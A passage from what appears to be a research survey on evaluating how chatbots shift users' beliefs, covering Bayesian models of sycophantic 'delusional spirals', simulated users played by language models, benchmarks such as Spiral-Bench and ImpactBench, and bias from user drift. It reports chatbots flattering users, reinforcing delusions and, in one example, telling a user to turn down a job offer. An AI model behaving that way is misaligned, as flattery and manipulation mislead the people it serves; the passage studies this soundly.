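The other remedy is to warn the user. The forewarned user knows that the bot may flatter but not how often, so she starts by treating every value of π as equally likely and revises that estimate along with her belief about vaccines. If the bot agrees with everything, she notices and discounts what it reports, so her belief stays near 50%, whereas if it rarely flatters, she learns the truth. Spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial bot for π from 0.1 to 0.5, then declined from 0.6 as the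 flattery became easier to spot. The truthful flatterer was more dangerous to her than the one that invents facts, probably because selected truths are harder to detect.

These increases are small. According to PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds*, the paper's chart for forewarned users goes up only to 1.5%, compared with 60% for naive users. Konigsberg found less than 0.2% at every value of π, but used half as many rounds and at most 1,500 conversations per setting, which is too few to detect such a small rise. Bayes' rule keeps the numbers low, because a reasoner who starts at 50% and has a correct picture of the bot can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the kinds of bot she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that even 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. That is a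 good reason for developers to care, but the warning still prevents nearly all of the spirals in the model.

Counting spirals can miss subtler effects. In Konigsberg, the user goes on to talk to another simulated person for ten rounds. At π = 0.8, this listener's belief in the truth ended up 9.8 points lower than if the user had talked to an impartial bot, and still 9.4 points lower if the user had been forewarned. The forewarned user seems to have had nearly the same effect because she learned very little. She stays near 50%, and naive users also average near 50% because the deluded and the correct cancel out, so both groups have about equally little truth to pass on. This seems likelier than Konigsberg's explanation, that forewarned users' moderate views raise no suspicion, because the simulated listener treats every report as honest and so can't be suspicious. Readers can check such explanations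 against the equations because the simulation's rules are explicit.

### Is an ideal reasoner the hardest to mislead?

Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal user as an upper bound on how robust we can expect people to be. If a perfect reasoner spirals, they argue, we shouldn't be surprised when people do. Konigsberg makes the same argument about beliefs that spread from person to person.

This shows that a spiral doesn't require a reasoning error, which is a good answer to anyone who blames the victims for lazy thinking. Some real people may still be harder to mislead than the ideal one, because errors can also protect people.

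A stubborn user who gives each report half its proper weight needs a lead of 23 reports to reach 99% confidence, where the ideal user needs 12. If the chatbot flatters half the time, her chance of ever reaching 99% is about 25%, compared with 31% for the ideal user. Someone who ignores the chatbot completely can't be misled by it. Neither of them reasons ideally, but both are more robust than the ideal user, who was supposed to be the upper bound. However, they also learn less from an honest chatbot, and they keep a false belief for longer if they arrive with one.

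The effect of inattention depends on which reports the user misses. A user who misses half of them at random has, in effect, a 50-round conversation. Konigsberg's 50-round results are close to the original 100-round ones, so random inattention makes little difference at high levels of flattery. A user who notices only the reports that agree with what she just said is much worse off. Even with an impartial bot, about 26% of such users would become 99% sure of the false view, so in this case the ideal user is more robust.

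Calling the naive user "ideal" is also generous. She calculates perfectly but wrongly assumes that the bot picks its reports at random. A person who is bad at probability but recognizes flattery could easily do better. The naive user also states her opinion every round, which Bayes' rule doesn't require. If she tossed a coin to decide which view to state, the always-flattering bot would mislead her 23% of the time instead of 50%. She has no friends, newspapers or doctor to consult, and she never ends the conversation.

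Some evidence suggests that the mechanism affects people. Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, with a chatbot supplying further sequences over three rounds. The rule was that all the numbers are even. With GPT-5.1's default behavior, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% when the chatbot drew from a list of random even numbers. Some of that gap could come from dropouts, since 16.1% of the random-sequence group never gave a final confidence rating, the highest share of any group. The experiment didn't compare people with an ideal reasoner, who might also need more than three sequences, so it doesn't show which is harder to mislead.

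*The Dynamics of Delusion (2026)* looks for the feedback loop in real chat logs from people with delusions, where 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion. A statistical model in which each side influences the other fitted the logs significantly better than one without the chatbot's influence on the person. But with about 390,000 messages, even a weak influence would be statistically significant, and conversations that involve delusions can't be used to estimate how often ordinary ones go the same way. The loop appears to exist in people, but researchers have to measure how strongly it affects a given person, because the ideal user doesn't set a limit on that effect.

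### A user with several connected beliefs

Real users' beliefs are rarely isolated, and chatbots don't send them bare facts worth a factor of 1.5 each. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) built a simulated user that can read an argument and has reasons for its beliefs. These beliefs form a Bayesian network, a set of statements joined by arrows, with probabilities for each statement given the ones that point to it.

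The researchers made 27 such networks, each for one debating proposition. In the network for "Social media are making people stupid", one chain leads from the belief that feeds shorten attention spans, through the belief that this impairs thinking, to the proposition. A language model wrote four related beliefs for each proposition and drew the arrows. A second model then rated how likely a randomly chosen American adult would be to give each combination of true and false answers, and those ratings supplied the numbers. The researchers then removed arrows with no clear effect and beliefs that no longer led to the proposition, which left an average of 3.45 beliefs per network.

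When a message arrives, a language model splits it into at most five "atoms", each a single claim or appeal. It rates how far each atom supports the persuader's side (from 0 to 1), how relevant it is to each belief, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or the speaker's authority. Each simulated user responds to only one of those three styles, which determines the strength φ of each atom. For an atom on the persuader's side, the program multiplies the odds of the belief it targets by:

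1 + (φ/3) × relevance × 2(support − 0.5)

An atom on the other side divides the odds in the same way, and the direction flips if accepting the belief would hurt the persuader's case. Suppose the persuader writes that children who scroll all day can't finish a page, and the atom gets a support of 0.9, a relevance of 0.9 and a strength of 1. The factor is then 1.24, which raises a belief from 50% to 55%. If people who accept that belief have a 66% chance of accepting the proposition, and people who reject it have a 34% chance, the proposition rises from 50% to 51.7%. Finally, a language model writes the user's reply, with the updated beliefs in its instructions.

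The network records which belief changed, at which turn and in response to which words. A tester could delete one sentence from the assistant's message, rerun the turn and see whether the user still changes her mind. Chandra and colleagues' user doesn't allow such detailed tests, but because she has only one belief, tipping points and spiral rates are easy to calculate. They would be very hard to calculate for a user whose updates depend on how a language model interprets each message.

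Explicit numbers aren't necessarily measured, though. In the vaccine model, the factor of 1.5 follows from how often each kind of fact occurs in the two possible worlds. In the network, the factor comes from a language model's ratings and a formula that the researchers chose. The formula doesn't discount an argument the user has already heard, although the paper found that bare restatements of the proposition moved this user less than real arguments did. Stubbornness can also arise by accident. Moore and colleagues checked 2,700 starting states for how hard it would be to shift the proposition by ten points through a single belief. In 344 of them, no belief could do it in the required direction without exceeding a very high limit on effort. Those users are hard to persuade because of how a language model filled in a table, and nobody checked whether the matching people are also hard to persuade.

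The set of beliefs is also fixed. A network for the nurse with $8,000 in savings might include "shares beat cash over twenty years" and "I may need this money soon". If the assistant tells her that her employer will match her pension contributions, the program has to either treat this as an argument about one of her existing beliefs or ignore it. Moore and colleagues would like future versions to let the network change during the conversation, and they acknowledge that building a network for every topic may be impractical.

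Their user also lacks much of what happens between people. An appeal to authority can push her harder, but she doesn't come to trust the assistant over an evening. An emotional appeal has no lasting effect on her mood, and a message that insults her profession doesn't make her more stubborn. The Bayesian user is even simpler, because she treats flattery only as evidence and doesn't enjoy it. In studies that Chandra and colleagues cite, some participants who noticed a chatbot's flattery welcomed it, and Torres kept spiraling after he had begun to suspect his chatbot of flattering him.

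Both users also lack preferences. The nurse's network can represent a change in whether she thinks shares beat cash, but not in how much risk she would accept for a larger pension. To test whether an assistant makes her more willing to take risks, a tester would have to add her preferences and a rule for how they change. The recommender simulations show how much the results would then depend on that rule.

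## Simulated users played by language models

The belief network in the previous section included only the beliefs its designers had chosen for the nurse in advance, and none of them concerned her pension. A language model playing the nurse can talk about her pension, her rent or her sister's losses on crypto without that preparation. But it doesn't store a number for how strongly she believes something, so the tester has to ask her or judge from what she writes.

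### Personas, invented and real

The quickest way to build such a user is to write a short persona prompt, like the description of the 34-year-old nurse with $8,000 in savings. This works with any model and on any topic, and a tester can change one detail and rerun the conversation. Evaluators often add instructions about how the user should behave. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy, gives each simulated user a profile, a texting style and a plan with the arguments she can use on each turn. Even a detailed prompt leaves out most facts about a person, and the model has to invent the rest.

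A persona can also come from a real person's survey answers or posts, which leaves less to invent. Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, gave GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, five posts by a Reddit user and told it to reply in that user's style. To test the likeness, they compared how often the simulated and real users used different kinds of words, such as words about feelings or social life. The simulated user's word use correlated at 0.75 to 0.80 on average with that of the person it imitated, compared with 0.61 to 0.70 for a random person from the same matched group.

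So the model does learn something about the individual writer from five posts, but style is easier to learn than how readily the writer changes their mind. Two people can write alike and differ greatly in how easily they are persuaded, and five posts will rarely include one where someone changes the writer's mind.

### Training a model on real users' messages

Both kinds of persona usually run on a model trained to be an assistant, and assistants don't write like users. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 343,951 real ChatGPT conversations to write the user's side. GPT-4o first summarised what each user wanted, without the details. The new model then learned to produce the user's next message from that summary and the conversation so far, and to end the conversation where the real user had stopped. The larger of their two versions is UserLM-8b.

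They compared it with several assistants that had instructions to play a user, including tips such as making the occasional typo. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Measure (0 to 100) | GPT-4o playing a user | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Overlap with the wording of the summary | 7.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Ending the conversation when the real user did | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
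| Looking human-written to an AI-text detector | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Staying in the user's role | 38.9 | 94.0 | – |
| Sticking to the original goal | 71.0 | 94.7 | – |

In the role test, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, gave an answer 61% of the time, even though the user was supposed to need one. A simulated user who slips into the assistant's role like this isn't much use as a test subject.

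A model that is a stronger assistant doesn't necessarily simulate users better. GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini on three of the six measures: ending the conversation, staying in role and sticking to the goal. Both models are old, and newer ones may stay in role better. For *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, ten experts from the project rated the users played by Claude Sonnet 5 as somewhat or very realistic in 81% of 86 conversations, but such ratings are a weaker check than a comparison with real messages.

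Naous and colleagues then had the simulated users bring 65 maths and programming tasks to GPT-4o. It scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They conclude that cooperative simulated users make assistants look better than they are. That is probably part of the explanation, but UserLM-8b also revealed only about 76% of the necessary information, compared with 85% when GPT-4o played the user, and it often added demands of its own, such as a particular name for a function. No people brought the same tasks to GPT-4o, so we don't know which score is closer to the one it would get with real users. The experiment shows that replacing the simulated user can change an assistant's score by 17 points.

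UserLM-8b has a more basic limitation for measuring preference shifts. It takes a goal but no biography or opinions, and it imitates users in general. A tester can have it ask about investing but has no reliable way to make it a cautious nurse who starts at 40 on the investing statement. Naous and colleagues suggest training versions for particular groups, which would help.

### Giving the user an inner state

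Duan, Huang and Wei (2026), in *LifeSim*, add structure around the language model. Their design follows a theory in which people act on beliefs, desires and intentions. The user's beliefs consist of a long-term profile and some guesses about what is happening now, given the time, place and weather. The program looks up nine things the user might want, removes any that don't fit the situation, ranks the rest and picks one at random:

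probability of picking the option ranked r ∝ e<sup>−r</sup>

With nine options left, the first has a 63% chance and the second 23%. A nurse leaving a night shift in the rain might most want a lift home, then something to eat. Before writing each of her replies, the program stores what the assistant told her, infers her emotion and decides whether she continues the conversation. If the assistant repeats itself, she reacts badly.

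This makes the user easier to inspect, because a tester can remove one step and see what changes. When Duan and colleagues removed the memory step from one version, language-model judges' ratings of the user's consistency with her profile fell from 96.0 to 86.0. Human raters, who looked at only 30 scenarios, saw a drop of about one point. They also found her less natural, while the language-model judges' ratings of naturalness barely changed. The extra steps seem to help, but human and language-model judges differ on how much.

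LifeSim keeps its simulated users' long-term preferences fixed by design, so a persuasive assistant cannot change them. This suits its purpose of testing whether assistants can work out what a user wants. GPT-5 recognised 79.5% of the stated wants and 52.2% of the unstated ones. To study preference shifts with LifeSim, researchers would have to add a rule for changing those preferences. Its scenarios also leave out specialised financial decisions.

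### Scoring the simulated user

A tester can measure either what happens to a simulated user or how the assistant treats it. Shimgekar and colleagues measured what happens to the user. They built users from the posts of 1,166 people who wrote often in Reddit forums on subjects such as paranoia, hallucinations and depersonalisation (a feeling of being detached from oneself). For comparison, they drew on people who posted about subjects such as cooking and engineering and never in mental-health forums. Each simulated user talked for 34 turns with GPT-5, a Llama model or a Qwen model.

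A classifier, a program trained to tell posts in delusion-related forums from posts in the other forums, scored every turn from 0 to 1. With GPT-5 as the assistant, users from delusion-related forums had an average score of 0.75, which rose by 0.021 per turn, while the other users had an average score of 0.37, which fell by 0.013 per turn. Results with the other two assistants were very similar. Talk of reality being fake rose faster than any other theme. The assistants sometimes responded to it by saying, for example, that some philosophers have proposed simulation theories.

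The paper's "Treatment" and "Control" groups differ in who the users are. Both groups talked to the same assistants, and neither had a baseline without an assistant. A language model that continues five paranoid posts for 34 turns might write more paranoid messages whatever it talks to, so the rising score does not show that the assistants caused the change.

A further experiment provides better evidence because it changes the assistant but keeps the same users. The researchers gave the assistant the user's latest score before each reply. With GPT-5, the scores of users from delusion-related forums went from rising by 0.021 per turn to falling by 0.019, and the other assistants showed the same reversal. Two people who read 100 of the conversations mostly agreed with the classifier. Their judgement of whether delusion-related language was falling matched the condition 88% of the time. So the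 assistant's replies affect what these simulated users write.

It is harder to say whether they affect anything like belief. A classifier that has learned to separate paranoia forums from cooking forums will give a lower score if the assistant changes the subject to food, and the researchers accept that the score may partly reflect topic. The score can also be high for someone who feels unreal but knows that this is a symptom. GPT-5-nano determines how far each reply moves the simulated user, so if it is more easily swayed than the Reddit users it imitates, both the rise and the fall in the score are too steep.

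### Scoring the assistant

Suppose the simulated nurse writes that she might put all $8,000 into one stock, and the assistant replies that she has a rare instinct for markets. A tester can mark that reply as flattery whether or not she goes on to buy the stock, but if the test measures how the nurse responds, her next answer has to be what a real nurse would say.

Scoring the assistant's replies depends less on how malleable the simulated users are than measuring belief shifts does. If simulated nurses change their beliefs twice as much as real ones, the measured shift is twice as large. The assistant's first reply stays the same because it comes before the nurse can change. Malleability can affect later replies only through what she writes next. A nurse who now thinks she is a genius will send more excited messages, and the assistant may flatter her more in return.

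Some evaluations hardly need the user to change. In *SPINE* (2026), the simulated user presses a false claim for up to 25 turns, and a judge (another language model) scores how firmly the assistant holds to the truth, from 4 (firmest) to 0. One assistant scored 4 through turn 9 and gave in at turn 12. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested eight models on 16 structured conversations of 12 turns each. The user's delusions grew as the scenario required, and the study scored only the models' replies.

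Paech's *Spiral-Bench* uses a "highly suggestible" simulated user. Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, plays a trusting seeker and is instructed to be willingly led. It holds 30 conversations of 20 turns with each assistant, on subjects such as conspiracies, AI consciousness and the user's own grand theories. A judge looks for nine behaviours in the assistant's replies, including pushback, praise and treating a delusion as true. The first scores, from summer 2025, ranged from above 86 out of 100 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 to 22.4 for DeepSeek-R1-0528, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*.

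A suggestible simulated user is suitable for testing whether an assistant will lead a willing follower astray. The same user would be useless for measuring belief shift, because it has already been prompted to change its beliefs.

The choice of persona can affect an assistant's score, so a ranking based on one kind of simulated user may not hold for another. *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025) found that Claude 4 Sonnet did badly on *Spiral-Bench* but well with a different set of personas, and concluded that the model was vulnerable to the particular type of user in *Spiral-Bench*.

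ImpactBench reduces this dependence by setting some of the simulated user's moves in advance. Claude Sonnet 5 plays a teenager or an adult for at most six turns, and at chosen turns it must make a particular move, such as contesting the last reply or revealing a deadline. Every assistant therefore faces similar pressure even if the conversations go differently. In a smaller test, the planned objectives covered differed between repeats of a conversation 6.1% of the time with these set moves and 18.9% of the time without them.

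The benchmark covers ten models, 48,540 conversations and 809 measures of behaviour. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful one in 53.1%. The differences between models were much larger for harmful behaviour, which GPT-5.6 Terra avoided 68.4% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Flash 29.8%. The simulated users are trying to provoke such behaviour, so these figures don't estimate how often people meet it. Experts on the project thought 71% of the conversations they reviewed put significant or extreme pressure on the assistant.

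In one conversation, a user was choosing between a stable job and a better one in another city. GPT-5.6 Terra began with a framework for comparing them, but when the user got frustrated and demanded an answer, it told the user to turn down the offer. It backed off when challenged. A benchmark of assistant behaviour would count that instruction as making the user's decision. To evaluate preference shift, we would also want to know whether the user now cared less about a career and more about staying near friends, but we can't determine that from the transcript.

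ImpactBench's developers acknowledge that the benchmark can't represent belief change, and that passing its test of support for users' independence doesn't show that anyone became more independent. Scoring the assistant avoids most of the malleability problem because it doesn't measure the effect on the user. Measuring that effect requires experiments with people, like the one with 800 participants, which found that flattery made them more certain they had been in the right.

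### What an evaluator needs to record

Changing the simulated user can matter as much as changing the assistant, so other researchers need enough detail to recreate the user. That starts with the exact model that plays it, along with the assistant, the judge and the dates. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) reran 14 of the *Spiral-Bench* conversations in October 2025 and compared them with the originals from August. GPT-5 showed about ten times more harmful than protective behaviour in August and roughly the reverse in October, although the model name and programming interface were the same. They also found that GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through that interface as on ChatGPT's website, where most people use it.

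The choice of judge needs the same attention. In ImpactBench, GPT-5.6 Luna judged every conversation, including its own, and ranked second on both overall scores, behind Terra, a related model. Those rankings may be accurate, since the judge agreed with most human reviewers in 83.3% of the cases checked, but a second judge from another company would make them easier to trust.

The record should include the complete prompt, because a single line, such as the instruction to be willingly led, can decide the result. It should also include the user's starting beliefs, and whether the tester wrote them into the prompt or asked the user before the conversation. In the Reddit study, scores rose for one group of users and fell for the other, though both groups talked to the same assistants. The starting score also limits how far a user can move, since a nurse who starts at 90 out of 100 on the investing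 statement can rise by only 10 points.

Limits on what a simulated user knows are easier to forget. The model playing the nurse was trained on far more text about index funds than she has read. Unless the prompt states what she doesn't know, the simulated nurse may reject a bad argument that would fool a real nurse, or accept a technical one that a real nurse wouldn't follow. *TEA-Bench* (2026), a test of emotional support, fixes what each simulated user knows for the whole conversation. Stating these limits in the prompt may not be enough, since GPT-4o often answered the question it was supposed to ask.

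Finally, the evaluator has to record when the conversation stops. ImpactBench allows six turns, *Spiral-Bench* 20 and the Reddit study 34. All are short compared with the worst real cases. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, an average of more than 20,000 each.

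A fixed length can also keep a chat going after any real conversation would have ended. The seeker in *Spiral-Bench* is told never to end the chat. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations with ChatGPT-5, the seeker finally agreed to call a crisis line, then reported being in an ambulance and later at the hospital, while it kept chatting. ChatGPT-5 responded positively, and the graders scored those replies along with the rest.

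## Comparing the same simulated user with and without the assistant

The Reddit study of delusional language had no baseline without an assistant, although adding one would have taken little work. A prompted simulated user is only text, so the tester can paste the same persona into two fresh conversations, and neither can affect the other.

### Running the comparison

Take the nurse with $8,000 in savings and the statement that investing more money is generally beneficial. A run has six steps:

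1. Write her persona and set her starting belief, say 50 out of 100.
2. Copy the persona, word for word, into each condition. In one she talks to the assistant, and in the other she gets the baseline.
3. Let the conversations run for the same number of turns, with the same model and settings playing the nurse.
4. Copy each finished conversation and ask the copy how strongly she accepts the statement.
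5. Repeat many times, then do the same with other personas.
6. Average the final ratings in each condition and subtract.

Moore and colleagues ran ordinary prompted users alongside their belief network. They put the opening question and its answer into the prompt to set the user's starting belief, so the model didn't have to infer it.

The copy in step 4 keeps the measurement out of the conversation. If the nurse says "62" in the main chat, that number becomes part of the model's input for her next message and may make her later answers more consistent with it. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, had language models play Korean citizens debating policy, asked for each citizen's position privately, and never put the answer back into the debate. *The Illusion of Intervention* gives every question its own branch, so that an answer about party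 loyalty can't influence an answer about immigration.

Branching also lets a tester ask the simulated user for a rating after every turn. Moore and colleagues asked people for ratings after every turn, although people can't be branched, and found that about half hardly changed their ratings. The others changed theirs a lot early on and then went part of the way back, so a single rating at the end would have missed the largest change.

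*The Illusion of Intervention* ran each of its 100 personas 30 times in each condition, which makes 6,000 runs for most of its models. Running one persona another thousand times gives a more precise figure for that persona but no information about anyone else, so a margin of error that counts every run as a separate person will be much too small.

### Choosing the baseline

Suppose the nurse starts at 50. She ends at 62 if she talks to the assistant about investing, at 57 if she reads a fact sheet instead, and at 51 if she chats about something unrelated.

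| Assistant's 62 compared with | Shift | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Her starting belief (50) | 12 | How far she moved, for any reason |
| The fact sheet (57) | 5 | What the conversation adds to reading the facts |
| The unrelated chat (51) | 11 | What discussing investing does, beyond chatting as such |

If most people would otherwise read a bank's leaflet, the 5 is the most useful figure for deciding whether to release the assistant. The 11 is better for finding out whether the assistant affects people at all. The 12 is the least useful, because simulated users change their answers even without help. When Jang and colleagues asked their simulated citizens the same question again, with no discussion in between, 16% of the answers changed (5% to 30% depending on the model). The changes mostly cancelled out, so they affect averages less than claims about individual users.

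An unrelated chat also doesn't show how much simulated users change just from writing about the topic themselves. Jang and colleagues also ran their debates with each participant able to see only its own earlier remarks. In five of the six models, the groups ended up with nearly the same split of opinion as in the real debates. Some of the nurse's 11 points could likewise come from her own writing about investing. A tester can check by having her write about it for the same number of turns with nobody replying.

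The choice of baseline matters just as much with real people. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked 903 Americans for a conspiracy theory they believed, then measured the belief before and after an intervention. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation with a chatbot that argued against the theory, by 11.8 after a single tailored message from the same model, and by 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. The conversation therefore lowered belief by about 13 points more than the unrelated chat and about 3 points more than the message, and the 3-point difference could be due to chance.

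Tappin points out in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that a different baseline can reverse an effect. A chatbot that discusses people's quarrels may look harmful compared with anonymous strangers on Reddit, but harmless or helpful compared with a sympathetic spouse or brooding alone. This kind of reversal may have happened in Akbulut and colleagues' health task, where a chatbot with a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate strengthened people's existing leanings less often than the persuasive information cards did.

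### Why a large shift may be harmless

Costello and colleagues' participants started out about 80% confident in their theories. The evidence clearly contradicts many of those theories, so the 14.6-point fall in confidence was mostly a correction of error. In a separate experiment with 1,290 people, the usual chatbot lowered belief by 10.9 points, and a version told to persuade without evidence or reasoning lowered it by 3.8. If an evaluation counted every change in belief as harm, the chatbot that used facts would score as nearly three times as harmful as the one that avoided them.

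The nurse's 11 points are just as ambiguous. The assistant may have explained that her employer matches pension contributions, or it may have told her that all her colleagues were getting rich without her. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. On their account, an assistant that plays on fear or guilt to get around someone's reasoning does harm even if it fails to persuade. A changed belief is a harmful outcome only if the change goes against the person's interests.

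A tester therefore needs the transcript and some view of what would be good for the nurse, as well as the change in what she believes or wants. The tester could compare that change with one considered safe, as in the recommender work, but someone would still have to decide what is safe.

### How identical users become different people

Even with a sensible baseline, the 11 points may not be due to the assistant, because the two copies of the nurse may have become different people. *The Illusion of Intervention* calls this user drift. In its example, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to two health coaches, one who discusses his training in technical terms and one who speaks in general terms. To make the conversation coherent, the model may play a serious athlete with the technical coach and a less active man with the other. If the general coach gets better ratings, we can't tell whether that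 coach is more helpful or just has a client who is easier to please.

A real man's training history is fixed before he meets a coach. The simulated man's persona specifies only that he is 30 and male, so the model fills in the rest from the conversation so far, including what the coach has said. This is a reasonable way to continue a text, since people who discuss training in technical terms are often athletes. In an experiment, though, it means the treatment can change the background the subject is supposed to have had before the treatment began.

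Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found the same fault in simulated shopping. They told GPT-4o-mini the current price of a product and asked what the shopper had paid last time. The model gave higher past prices when the current price was higher, although the current price can't affect what a shopper has already paid. The simulated purchases were also wrong, peaking at middling prices, whereas in a survey of about 1,000 people covering 40 products, purchases fell as prices rose.

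Gui and Toubia attribute the fault to an ambiguous prompt. "The price is $8. Do you buy?" could mean either what this shopper would do if an experimenter set the price at $8, or what shoppers who come across a price of $8 usually do. Similarly, the tester simulating the nurse wants to know what she would believe if someone had her talk to the assistant, but the model may instead supply what nurses who have conversations like this one tend to believe.

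### The argument in formulas

Let L be the written persona, x the traits it leaves out, a the condition (1 for the assistant, 0 for the baseline) and Y the final rating. In a randomised experiment on people who fit the persona, the average final rating is:

E[Y(a) | L] = Σ<sub>x</sub> E[Y | a, x, L] × P(x | L)

That is the average rating of each kind of person in that condition, weighted by how common that kind of person is. Chance decides who gets the assistant, so the weights are the same in both conditions. In a simulation, the model reads the conversation before it settles the missing traits, and the average becomes:

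E[Y | a, L] = Σ<sub>x</sub> E[Y | a, x, L] × P(x | a, L)

The only change is the a in the last term, which means that the mix of people can now depend on the condition.

Suppose the persona doesn't say whether the nurse is bold or cautious with money. Bold nurses end at 70 with the assistant and 65 with the baseline, and cautious ones at 50 and 45, so the true effect is 5 points for everyone. Talk of investing leads the model to play a bold nurse in 70% of runs with the assistant, compared with 40% with the baseline. The averages are then:

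assistant: 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 50 = 64

baseline: 0.4 × 65 + 0.6 × 45 = 53

The tester sees an effect of 11 points. To find how much of it comes from drift, keep the condition fixed and change only the mix of nurses. Going from 40% to 70% bold raises the average by 6 points in either condition, which leaves the true 5. In general:

observed effect = true effect + bias from drift

The bias can also hide an effect. If the two mixes were swapped, the averages would be 58 and 59, and a persuasive assistant would seem to have had almost no effect. More runs would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

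### Checking traits that should not change

A tester can't see all the traits a model has filled in without stating them, but can ask about some of them. *The Illusion of Intervention* borrows the negative control outcome from epidemiology, which is an outcome the treatment shouldn't be able to affect. At the end of each conversation, in a separate branch, the tester asks the simulated user about a fixed trait and compares the answers across conditions. For the nurse, the tester could ask whether her parents owned shares when she was a child.

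The paper measures the difference with the total variation distance. For each possible answer, take the gap between its shares in the two conditions, then add up the gaps and halve the total:

TVD = ½ Σ<sub>z</sub> |P(z | assistant) − P(z | baseline)|

If 60% of the nurses who talked to the assistant say their parents owned shares, compared with 35% of those in the baseline, the TVD is ½ × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25. This means a quarter of the nurses in one group would have to change their answer for the groups to match. A TVD of 0 means the two groups have the same distribution of answers, and 1 means they have no answers in common.

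Small samples inflate the TVD, because two groups rarely match exactly even without drift. For a yes-or-no trait that splits evenly, chance alone produces an average TVD of about 0.10 with 30 runs per condition and about 0.25 with five. A tester can find the noise level by running the baseline twice and comparing the results.

Three experiments in the paper tested for drift. Each compared two opposite treatments, so none had a neutral baseline, but the same formulas apply. The personas started with only an age and a sex, taken from real people in existing datasets.

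In the survey experiment, simulated respondents read a statement saying either that border security should be a top concern or that enforcement should matter less than reform. They then said whether reducing illegal immigration should be a high or low priority. The statements weren't supposed to change respondents' citizenship, race, party, ideology or the priority they gave to five other issues, such as health care and climate change.

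In the book and film experiments, the user asked an assistant for a recommendation. The assistant discussed one title and was instructed to be biased for or against it. After several turns, the user rated their chance of reading or watching it from 1 to 4. The fixed traits were citizenship, race, party, ideology and whether the user had already heard of the title.

Drift appeared in all three experiments, though the amount varied a lot between models. The paper suggests that models drift more when they are better at inference, and in the film experiment the two models the researchers expected to be weakest drifted very little. But one of them, the small Gemma-3-4B, had an especially large TVD in the survey, so ability can't be the whole explanation. The results for Gemini 3 Flash are the hardest to interpret, because the researchers could afford only ten personas and five runs of each.

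### Adding the missing traits

*The Illusion of Intervention* adds missing traits to the persona in rounds, so that the model doesn't invent them. After each conversation, the tester asks the user about a further trait, such as religion. The tester pools one persona's answers from both conditions, picks one at random, and writes it into both copies of the persona before the next round. Pooling the answers keeps the added trait from favouring either condition. The rounds continue until the TVD is low enough.

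The researchers added traits two at a time, beginning with region, income, education, marital status, religion and religious attendance. They then moved on to 20 questions chosen for the topic, such as how the respondent saw immigration's effect on the local economy, or how many films the user watched in a year.

In the survey, the TVD fell overall, but in several models it first rose as the researchers added region, income, education and marital status, which means these generic demographics made the two groups less alike. The paper compares this to a known problem in statistics, where adjusting for only some of the relevant differences between groups can increase the bias. Adding religion seemed to help in many models across all three experiments, and the topic questions lowered the survey's TVD further. With books and films, many models improved clearly, but GPT-OSS-20B hardly did.

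The measured effects also changed over the first few rounds and then settled. This suggests that drift had distorted the original estimates, since adding traits shouldn't change the effects much if the groups already match. Many people build personas from census categories, but a long list of demographics can make the comparison worse than giving only age and sex, even though the persona looks more thorough.

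Giving a simulated user too many traits can make it less accurate, even when the traits are relevant. Gui and Toubia compared simulated shoppers with a panel of real ones, starting with 14 demographic traits and adding others, such as thriftiness and personality, until there were 30. The errors shrank at first and then grew. They think the model gives too much weight to anything the prompt mentions. When they told simulated shoppers the price of a rival drink, the shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the rival, a much stricter rule than real people follow.

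Saying that the user has no particular view doesn't work well either. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, changed one trait in a persona, such as appetite for risk, and checked whether unrelated choices changed too, such as the colour of a phone case. If the persona also stated a clear colour preference, the colour choice rarely changed. At most 3.6% of the 477 test cases had a total variation distance (TVD) above 0.15. If the persona stated that the user had no preference, between 37.7% and 76.3% exceeded that threshold, depending on the model. The models could usually report correctly that the user had no preference, so a tester who only asked about it would miss the problem.

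The same fault affected simulated investors. Ren and colleagues offered them a volatile fund and a stable one, and told them the brochure colours were random. Replacing a cautious persona with a risk-loving one raised the chance of choosing the volatile fund by 95 percentage points when its brochure was vivid and the other muted, but by only 69.5 points when the colours were swapped. Three of the five models showed this gap. These experiments changed the persona rather than the conversation, but they suggest that writing "no strong political views" into the nurse's persona won't keep her political views constant.

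Gui and Toubia prefer instead to tell the model about the experiment. They explain in the prompt that the price was drawn at random, and ask the model to predict a customer's answer. This reduced the error in every model they tried, by between 1% and more than 60%. The method is harder to use in a conversation, because the model has to speak as the nurse for ten turns, not just predict one answer. A tester could give the explanation only with the final question, but by then the drift may already be in the transcript.

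### When the assistant really does change opinions

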